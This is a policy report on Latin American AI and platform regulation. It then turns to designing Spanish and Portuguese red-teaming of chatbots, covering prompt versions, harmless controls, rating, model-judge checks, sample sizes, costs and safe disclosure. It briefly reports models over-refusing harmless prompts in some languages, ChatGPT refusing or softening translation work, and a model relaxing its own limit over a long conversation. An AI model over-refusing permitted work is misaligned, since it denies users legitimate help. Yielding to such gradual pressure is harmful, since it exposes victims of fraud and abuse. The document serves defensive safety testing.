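Bill 2338/2023 would be Brazil's first general AI law. The Senate approved it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. AI legislation was still pending in Congress in September 2026, according to Lobato (2026) in *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias*.

The Senate's version sorts AI systems by risk, bans some uses and requires impact assessments for high-risk systems. Developers of the most powerful general models would have to test for foreseeable risks and reduce them. This general duty to test would apply to chatbots much more directly than the ruling on platforms does, but a company could try to meet it with results from tests in English. To close a language gap, the law or a later regulation would have to require tests in Brazilian Portuguese and say which results the developer must disclose.

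ANPD is building an AI centre to better analyse such systems, according to Lobato. If the centre can run its own tests, the agency will depend less on what companies tell it.

### Mexico, Colombia, Chile, Argentina and Peru

| Country | Rule | What it does about misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | "Olimpia Law" reforms, 2021 | Make it a crime to share intimate images without consent; prosecutors and judges can order platforms to remove real or simulated ones |
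| Colombia | Law 2502 of 2025 | Raises the penalty for impersonating someone with AI |
| Chile | Law 21.459 of 2022 | Punishes computer fraud and other cybercrimes |
| Argentina | Supreme Court ruling in *Rodríguez v. Google*, 2014 | Makes a search engine liable if it knows of unlawful content and does not act diligently |
| Argentina | Law 27.736 of 2023 | Lets judges order platforms to remove content that constitutes digital violence against women |
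| Peru | Law 32314 of 2025 | Makes the use of AI an aggravating factor in certain crimes |
| Peru | Regulation of the 2023 AI law, adopted in 2025 | Prohibits some uses of AI, including deceptive manipulation, and adds duties for high-risk systems |

Most of these rules apply after somebody has caused harm. A longer prison sentence may deter a swindler in Lima who uses a chatbot, but it gives the developer no reason to improve the chatbot's refusals in Peruvian Spanish. It also won't deter a criminal who operates from abroad and doesn't expect to face trial.

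The Argentine ruling comes closest to Brazil's approach. For manifestly unlawful content, such as child sexual abuse material, a private complaint can be enough to make a company liable. In less obvious cases, the victim needs an order from a court or another competent authority. The company therefore has to decide whether content is manifestly unlawful, which is difficult if its staff do not understand the local context.

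Chile's Chamber of Deputies approved an AI bill in October 2025 and sent it to the Senate. Other legislatures in the region were also considering AI bills in early 2026, so developers may face broader duties than those listed in the table.

### The missing language figures

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to publish the figures discussed earlier on moderator numbers and error rates by language. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the law. No rule in force in the six Latin American countries imposes an equivalent duty.

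| Duty | Brazil | European Union, under the DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Local representative | Yes | Yes, for companies without an office in the EU |
| Reasoned reply to complaints | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment | Yes, with details still to come | Yes, every year for very large platforms |
| Moderator numbers by language | No | Yes, for very large platforms |
| Automated error rates by language | No | Yes, for very large platforms |

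Germany's Network Enforcement Act made platforms describe the language skills of the teams that handled complaints, so a single country can impose such a duty. Brazil might not need a new law, because ANPD could try to require these figures in its rules implementing the decrees. Companies would probably object that the agency had exceeded its powers.

The European wording also fails to distinguish between varieties of a language, and a law that copied it would have the same gap. Brazil could instead ask platforms how many of their moderators know Brazilian usage, and regulators in Mexico or Chile could ask for figures by country or variety. A rule based on official languages could also cover Quechua, which is official in the parts of Peru where it predominates. Platforms might have to report that they have no moderators for a language, but users would still learn something they don't know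 now.

For chatbots, a regulator could instead ask developers for attack success and over-refusal rates in the local language, and for the time they take to ban abusive accounts.

### Does liability lead to excessive removal?

The main objection to Brazil's approach is that a company facing damages will delete lawful posts to protect itself. Article 19 originally required a court order for this reason. ARTIGO 19 (2025), a free-expression organisation, points out that the purpose stated in the article was to protect free expression and prevent censorship. Justice André Mendonça dissented from the 2025 ruling, arguing that platforms are not responsible for how their users exercise free expression, according to Folha do Progresso's *Com maioria, STF retoma quarta-feira julgamento sobre redes sociais*.

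In a hypothetical case, a moderator thinks a reported post has a 20% chance of being unlawful. The platform expects to pay 900 reais in damages and legal costs if it keeps an unlawful post, and to lose 100 reais through complaints and departing users if it deletes a lawful one. Keeping the post therefore costs 180 reais on average (20% of 900), and deleting it costs 80 (80% of 100). The platform saves money by deleting the post, even though it is probably lawful, and would do so whenever the chance of illegality exceeded 10%.

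The exception for reasonable doubt should change this calculation, because a 20% chance leaves plenty of doubt. But the platform has to show that it analysed the post carefully. If a review by someone who knows Brazilian law and slang costs more than 80 reais, deletion is still cheaper. A shortage of Portuguese-speaking moderators could therefore lead platforms to remove too many posts as well as miss harmful ones. Automated filters would add to the excessive removal, since they often mistake swearing for hate speech.

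The Court also ruled that a platform owes the author no compensation if it removes a post under the rule on serious crimes and a judge later orders it restored.

Defenders of the ruling can point to several safeguards. Defamation, the offence politicians could most easily use against critics, still requires a court order. Under the decree, platforms handling complaints about crimes must consider context, religious freedom, satire, and educational or journalistic purposes. ANPD cannot order the removal of individual posts or punish a company solely for one decision. Platforms also removed lawful posts under their own rules long before the ruling, and users now have a right to an explanation and an appeal. *Dever de cuidado e plataformas de internet no Brasil*, a policy brief, presents the duty of care as a way to balance competing rights and strengthen democratic control over moderation.

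A Colombian case supports the point about companies' own rules. In 2025, the Constitutional Court found that Meta had violated the free expression of Esperanza Gómez, an adult-film actress, by closing her Instagram account without a clear justification. Colombia had no liability regime like Brazil's, so that kind of legal pressure does not explain the closure. The old approach also forced victims to go to court while strangers copied their images.

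We found no measurement comparing removals before and after the Brazilian ruling. Germany offers a partial comparison. In the first half of 2018, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter rejected most complaints under the country's Network Enforcement Act despite the threat of large fines. This is evidence against indiscriminate removal, but some of the posts they did remove may have been lawful. The result also may not apply to Portuguese-language moderation, because German-language moderation was comparatively well staffed, at least at X in 2023.

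The effect in Brazil will be difficult to measure. Meta reduced its automatic removals in 2025, and 2026 was an election year, so the number of deleted posts could have changed for reasons unrelated to the Court. The decree's required annual reports will include the number of complaints, but platforms do not have to disclose how many lawful posts they removed by mistake.

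## How should a local red-teaming exercise be designed?

Developers and governments test AI models in many languages, but they seldom publish safety results for Spanish or Portuguese. Latin American researchers know the local threats, so they could help fill that gap. They would also need enough independent prompts, raters who apply the same standard in every language, and a developer or regulator that has agreed to act on the results.

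### Who tests these languages now

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes tests with harmful and harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The tests did not include Spanish or Portuguese. The overall rates combine all seven languages, so they could not show a weakness limited to one language.

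Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 99.8% as high in Spanish as in English on a broad knowledge test, and 99.4% as high in Brazilian Portuguese. These figures show that the model understands both languages very well, but a model can understand a harmful request and still comply with it.

OpenAI says its GPT-5 tests for disallowed content cover multiple languages. For GPT-5.6, it used conversations that represent difficult examples from real use. Brazil is one of ChatGPT's largest markets, so that set probably includes some Portuguese, but only separate results for each language would reveal a gap. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives results in 14 languages for an open-weight guard model, but warns that they measure performance in chat and do not directly assess how well the model classifies content.

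Developers can report safety figures separately for Spanish and Portuguese, as Meta did for harmful answers and wrongful refusals in its 2024 paper on Llama 3.

No Latin American country took part in two joint tests that government institutes ran through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the earlier one, a multilingual test, with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The later one tested AI agents for fraud, data leaks and cybersecurity (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025).

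*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a multilingual test in which the institutes put about 700 prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. They used English and up to nine other languages: Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes chose languages in which they had native expertise, so membership affects which languages are tested. The European Union took part, but French was the only Romance language included.

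AILuminate, a widely used safety benchmark, also lacks Spanish and Portuguese. It covers English, French and Chinese, and Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese are planned, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

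### Who could run an exercise

Much of the expertise is already in the region. Researchers at the Federal University of Goiás built MiJaBench, and the LACES team worked with community partners to collect stereotypes from 15 countries. Researchers at El Colegio de México know the emojis and songs that cartels use in job advertisements. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) brings together students and researchers. Permanent laboratories and senior safety researchers are scarcer, and groups that depend on short grants may struggle to retest a model a year later.

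Five kinds of organiser could run an exercise, and each has different strengths:

| Option | Coverage | Cost | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by the developer | Any language, including unreleased models | The developer pays | Low | Fast |
| Contracted annotators | Broad, if the contractor hires in each country | Medium to high | Depends on who pays and who may publish | Weeks |
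| University benchmark | Deep in one country or subject | Low in cash, high in researchers' time | High | Months or years |
| Public exercise | Many people and ideas, uneven quality | Medium | Depends on the organiser | Quick event, slow analysis |
| Regional institute | Several countries, repeated tests | High and permanent | High from companies, lower from governments | Slow to set up, then fast |

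A developer can test a model before anyone uses it and see which safeguard failed, while outsiders usually see only the final answer. But the developer also decides what to publish, and in this case it may have left out Spanish entirely.

Contractors can send many prompts quickly. Anthropic reports that one firm sent over 6,500 requests in about 74 hours to test Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, and another ran over 6,700 prompts for the same purpose. A contractor could test safeguards against fraud in Peruvian Spanish on a similar scale if it had funding and hired Peruvians.

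Public exercises are better at finding problems than at measuring them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Singapore brought together over 350 people from nine Asian countries to test models for stereotypes in regional languages, and they elicited more than 1,000. Because the participants chose what to try, that number reflects their persistence and imagination as well as the models' behavior. It is not an attack success rate (ASR), and comparing such counts between Mexico and Chile would mean little.

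A regional institute would be the best long-term host because it could keep prompts secret and repeat the same test on each new model. The Frontier Model Forum calls national safety institutes natural partners for this work. Its members have an interest in keeping sensitive results private, but the work does need secure facilities. Until a regional institute exists, a group of universities could run the exercise and hire local people to write prompts and rate responses. Brazil's data protection agency, ANPD, could host a Brazilian version in the AI centre it is building. Developers could provide access to their models but should not be able to veto publication.

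### Choosing countries, harms and prompts

Two countries and two or three harms are enough for a first round, such as fraud, criminal recruitment and threats in Mexico and Brazil. An exercise that covered every country and harm would test each too thinly to measure anything. Complaints to banks, consumer agencies and victims' groups are a better guide for choosing the harms than the categories in an English test set.

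A university should leave out chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, because testing these topics requires specialist judges and secure facilities. It should also leave out sexual material involving children, because just producing or storing a model's answers could be a crime.

#### Local authors

People who live in the chosen country should write the prompts, including some with direct experience of the harm, such as bank fraud investigators. Hiring native speakers does not guarantee a balance between countries. In AraSafe, an Arabic benchmark described by Mustafa and Wu, 110 native speakers from eight countries contributed 12,000 prompts, but about two-thirds of the contributors came from Egypt. A Latin American exercise could become mostly Mexican in the same way unless the organisers set a quota for each country.

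Authors should also write as people do on their phones. In an Indonesian test that Mustafa and Wu review, models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers far more often in colloquial Indonesian and regional languages. A Brazilian test could miss similar failures if its authors write textbook Portuguese instead of the colloquial Portuguese a swindler would use.

#### Three versions of each scenario

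Each scenario needs three versions, so that the effect of the language can be separated from the effect of local content. For tax fraud in Mexico, they would be:

- a local version in Mexican Spanish that mentions the SAT
- an English version about the American tax authority, the IRS
- a direct Spanish translation of the English version that still mentions the IRS

Comparing the English version with its translation reveals a language gap, because only the language has changed. Comparing the translation with the local version reveals the effect of local content, because both are in Spanish. If the organisers compared only the English and local versions, they could not separate the two effects.

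The American counterpart of each local scenario must be equally harmful. One way to keep the two versions close is the method of Kim and colleagues, who list the elements that each type of harmful request must contain, such as an act and a target, and then fill them in with details from national laws, court decisions and news. They start with English prompts, but a Latin American team could use the same list starting from the local scenario. Bilingual reviewers should then rate how serious each version is, without seeing the models' answers, and the main comparison should use only pairs with similar ratings.

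Some threats, such as *gota a gota* lending, have no close U.S. equivalent. The team can translate prompts about these threats into English, keeping the local details, and use them to measure the language gap, but should leave them out of the comparison between translated and local content.

Reviewers must also check local law. In the joint test, one Cantonese prompt about T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* was meant to test copyright violations. Vij and colleagues report that the Cantonese reviewers judged answers by Canadian law, under which Eliot's copyright had expired in 2016, so there was no violation to refuse. A Brazilian test could make the opposite mistake by treating the promotion of Nazi symbols as lawful speech.

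A person should do the translations, or at least check them. Mustafa and Wu report that when one research team asked ChatGPT to translate unsafe material, ChatGPT refused some items and altered others. A milder translation would make a model look safer in Spanish than it is.

#### Harmless controls

Every harmful prompt should have a harmless control with similar vocabulary, such as a request for advice on recognising a fake message from the SAT. Mustafa and Wu reviewed 27 safety benchmarks and found that only 5 systematically measured over-refusal. One of the five, LinguaSafe, found that Claude gave fewer harmful answers in Arabic and Thai than in English but was more often oversensitive in those languages. Without harmless controls, the test would have shown only the reduction in harmful answers.

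Native speakers should confirm that the controls are harmless, since reviewers rejected many of the "harmless" labels in the test by Neuwinger and colleagues.

#### The product and the conversation

The same model can perform very differently in different products. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to 5.3% of harmful prompts through the programming interface without extra instructions, but to only 0.5% in Anthropic's own app, where the company adds safety instructions. Testing only the programming interface would overstate the risk to people who use the app, while testing only the app would miss the risk from businesses that build on the model without those instructions. The organisers should record the model version, product and date for each answer.

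The exercise should also include some longer conversations. In child safety tests, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.9% of single harmful messages through the programming interface, but behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of longer conversations. The two tests use different scenarios and grading, so the gap does not measure the effect of length alone. Still, reviewers noticed that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in a conversation, much as Claude did with the attacker in Mexico.

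In Anthropic's tests, experts specify a fictional user's goals and personality, and another model writes that user's messages. Latin American experts could write the specifications, but native speakers would have to check that a simulated teenager from Recife sounds like a real one.

### Grading the answers

Raters should have more labels than "safe" and "unsafe". They need at least four, for harmful help, clear refusals, harmless but relevant answers, and irrelevant or incomprehensible answers. During the joint test, the institutes added a "not applicable" label because some answers did not fit the original choices.

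Shared example answers, each with an agreed label and a short explanation, help raters apply the labels consistently. The most useful examples cover borderline cases, such as an answer that warns the user and then helps anyway. Vij and colleagues found that annotators sometimes changed their judgement when they saw the same prompt again, so each answer should have at least three raters.

Separate English and Spanish panels may still interpret the anchors differently, a problem that Ford and colleagues could not rule out in their Mexican study. Bilingual raters could measure this difference by grading a random sample of answers in both languages. Raters should not know which model wrote an answer, and they should not see one another's labels until they have finished.

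#### Checking the model judge

A model judge can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but it needs a separate check in each language. Vij and colleagues report how often the judge disagreed with human reviewers in the joint test:

| Language | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Four languages, including English | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
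| Japanese | 18.9% |

French, the closest of these languages to Spanish and Portuguese, had a disagreement rate of 8.3%, which is larger than the five-point difference between languages that an exercise might try to detect. The judge erred most often when an answer opened with a warning and then gave harmful help, because the judge treated the warning as enough.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of prompts in both English and Spanish. If the judge detects 90% of those answers in English but only 60% in Spanish, the measured attack success rate (ASR) is 9% in English and 6% in Spanish. The model would look safer in Spanish only because the judge misses more harmful answers in Spanish.

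To prevent this, people should grade a random sample of answers from each language and country, including answers the judge called safe, so they can find unsafe ones it missed. If the judge performs poorly in one language, people should grade every answer in that language that matters for the main comparison.

### How many prompts are enough?

Suppose a model's true ASR is 5% in English and 10% in Spanish. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which they call 80% power. They also accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If the English and Spanish prompts are unrelated, the approximate number needed in each language is:

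n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

- p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, here 0.05 and 0.10
- 1.96 corresponds to the 5% chance of a false alarm
- 0.84 corresponds to 80% power

The part in square brackets is 0.0475 + 0.09, or 0.1375, and the squared difference between the rates is 0.0025. The result is 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 431 prompts per language. A slightly more exact formula gives 435, or 870 in total. Detecting smaller differences takes many more prompts, about 1,470 per language to tell 5% from 7.5%.

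The prompts must also be independent. Five wordings of one scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than five scenarios. If the correlation between wordings is 0.5, then 435 prompts made from 87 scenarios provide only about as much information as 145 independent ones. LatAm-RT has this problem because its 284 prompts come from eleven scenarios. Sending the same prompt ten times shows how much a model's answers vary but does not add a new scenario.

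#### What pairing changes

With the three-version design, each English prompt has a Spanish translation. Scenarios that fail in both languages, or in neither, say nothing about the difference between them. Only scenarios that fail in one language count, so the number of pairs needed depends on how much the failures overlap. In each row of the table, the ASR is still 5% in English and 10% in Spanish:

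| Fail in both languages | Fail only in Spanish | Fail only in English | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9.5% | 4.5% | about 437 |
| 3% | 7% | 2% | about 280 |
| 5% | 5% | 0% | about 155 |

In the top row, failures in the two languages are unrelated, and pairing doesn't reduce the number of scenarios needed. In the bottom row, every prompt that fails in English also fails in Spanish, and the exercise needs only about a third as many. Real models probably fall between the two. A pilot with 100 scenarios would give a rough idea of the overlap, but it would be prudent to plan for more pairs than the pilot suggests.

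#### Why small groups reveal little

Suppose a team writes 400 scenarios and divides them equally among four countries and five kinds of harm. Each country then has 100 scenarios, and each combination of country and harm has 20.

With 100 unrelated prompts per language, a test has only about a 27% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 10%. For the test to have 80% power, a country's rate would have to reach about 17%, or more than 40% with only 20 prompts. Pairing the prompts improves these figures if failures overlap, but a measurement based on 20 scenarios would still be imprecise.

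Looking at many small groups also produces false alarms. If the team runs 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no real differences exist, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" result. It might then report that a model is especially weak on fraud in Chile when the difference was due to chance.

The team should choose one or two main comparisons before it sees any answers, such as English against translated Spanish across all harms. It should also publish results by country and harm, with confidence intervals, because an overall average can hide a serious weakness. Twenty prompts are too few to rank countries, but their results can justify a larger test on that subject.

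Finding no failures is weak evidence too. If a model refuses all 50 prompts about recruitment, its true attack success rate could still be as high as about 6%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly notes that an absence of observed failures in the company's alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

#### What it might cost

According to Mustafa and Wu, researchers paid professional translators $19 to $54 an hour to translate and adapt the content of a 28-language benchmark. If a team in one country writes 450 scenarios, each with three harmful versions and three harmless controls, and tests four models, it will have 2,700 prompts and 10,800 answers. If each scenario takes an hour to write, translate and check, and three raters each spend two minutes on every answer, the work will take 1,530 hours.

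At those rates, labour would cost between $29,000 and $83,000, excluding management, computing, counselling and legal advice. That is a large sum for many universities in the region but a small one for a leading AI developer. Using a validated model judge to rate most of the answers would cut the labour cost considerably, since rating takes about 70% of the hours.

### Protecting people and prompts

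Authors and raters may spend weeks reading threats, hate speech and descriptions of abuse. Anthropic says it requires fair pay and safe workplace practices in its contracts with data-work platforms. A local exercise should meet at least that standard. People should be able to skip a subject without losing pay, limit their daily hours on disturbing material and see a counsellor. Paying by the hour instead of by the item removes the incentive to rush.

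Some risks to contributors come from outside the project. A Mexican who writes prompts about a cartel's recruitment methods could be in danger if the cartel learned their name. The team should store names separately from prompts and let contributors decide whether to be named in the publication. Subjects can also be personal for contributors, as when a Chilean whose relative disappeared under the dictatorship has to rate rumours about the disappeared.

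The team should get legal advice before it starts testing. A developer's terms may forbid attempts to get harmful answers, so the team needs written permission from the developer that protects good-faith testers from account bans and lawsuits. That permission cannot exempt testers from criminal law. In Brazil, for example, a lawyer should check how the team may store or quote answers that glorify Nazism. According to the Frontier Model Forum, tests about weapons or advanced cyberattacks may also come under export controls, which restrict who can read technical material and in which country.

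The prompts could help a criminal, and the successful answers could help even more. The team should encrypt both, record who opens them, and delete dangerous answers once it no longer needs them. Translation makes leaks more likely because more people and services handle the text. The Frontier Model Forum warns about translators, machine translation services and annotation platforms that nobody has vetted for such material.

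Keeping prompts secret weakens the exercise scientifically because outsiders cannot check them. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method, the anchors, the number of prompts per harm and the statistical code, and let accredited researchers inspect the rest under supervision. Secrecy also makes the prompts less likely to enter a model's training data. Even a new translation may not be a fair test if the model has already seen the English original.

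### Making sure that somebody fixes the failures

The team should report serious failures privately to the developer before publishing. Each report should state the model version, the country, the harm and why the model's answer is dangerous, since an engineer in San Francisco may not recognise the local reference. The team and the developer should agree on a contact person and a deadline in advance. Software security researchers often give companies 90 days, though a failure that is already hurting people may need a faster response.

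The team should give the developer only some of the prompts and hold back a random set to run before and after the fix. If the developer received all of them, it could train the model to refuse those exact sentences, and a retest would show a perfect score without any broader improvement. About 100 held-back scenarios would be enough to detect a drop in the attack success rate from 10% to 2%, provided the fix causes no new failures.

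The retest also needs the harmless controls, which MiJaBench left out when it retrained a small model. They would show whether a fix meant to stop a chatbot helping with Mexican tax fraud also makes it refuse harmless questions about the SAT, the country's tax authority.

#### The case against a report that changes nothing

A red-teaming exercise that stops at a report can leave people worse off. Raters have read disturbing material, public money has been spent, and criminals have learned which model is weakest at which task. The developer can also cite its participation as proof that it takes the region seriously.

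Better tests may not lead to better protection. Mustafa and Wu recommend local authors, dialects and controls, but acknowledge that nobody has established how much the systems people use improve when benchmarks are better designed. They reviewed 27 safety benchmarks and found only one with reported validation in a live production setting.

The report on the joint government test is careful but hard to act on. Vij and colleagues give average rates of acceptable answers of 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other, without saying which was Mistral Large and which was Gemma 2. Leaving this out was defensible because the main aim was to improve testing methods, but it means a school or bank could not use the result to choose the safer model.

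Defenders of such reports can reply that a correction may come later and from someone else. A bank can switch models, a regulator can demand an explanation, and another developer can learn from the failure. Brazil's ANPD, for instance, could ask a company why its chatbot fails in Portuguese, but only if somebody has measured the failure. Researchers can't force a company to cooperate, and a rule requiring its consent for testing would let the least responsible developers avoid scrutiny.

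An exercise is worth running when its organisers can name who will use the results and what decision the results could change. If they cannot, the money would be better spent on a smaller test for a developer or agency that has promised to respond. The developer of an open-weight model can correct only the next release, because it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. In that case, the most useful result may be a warning to schools, banks and agencies that are about to install the model.
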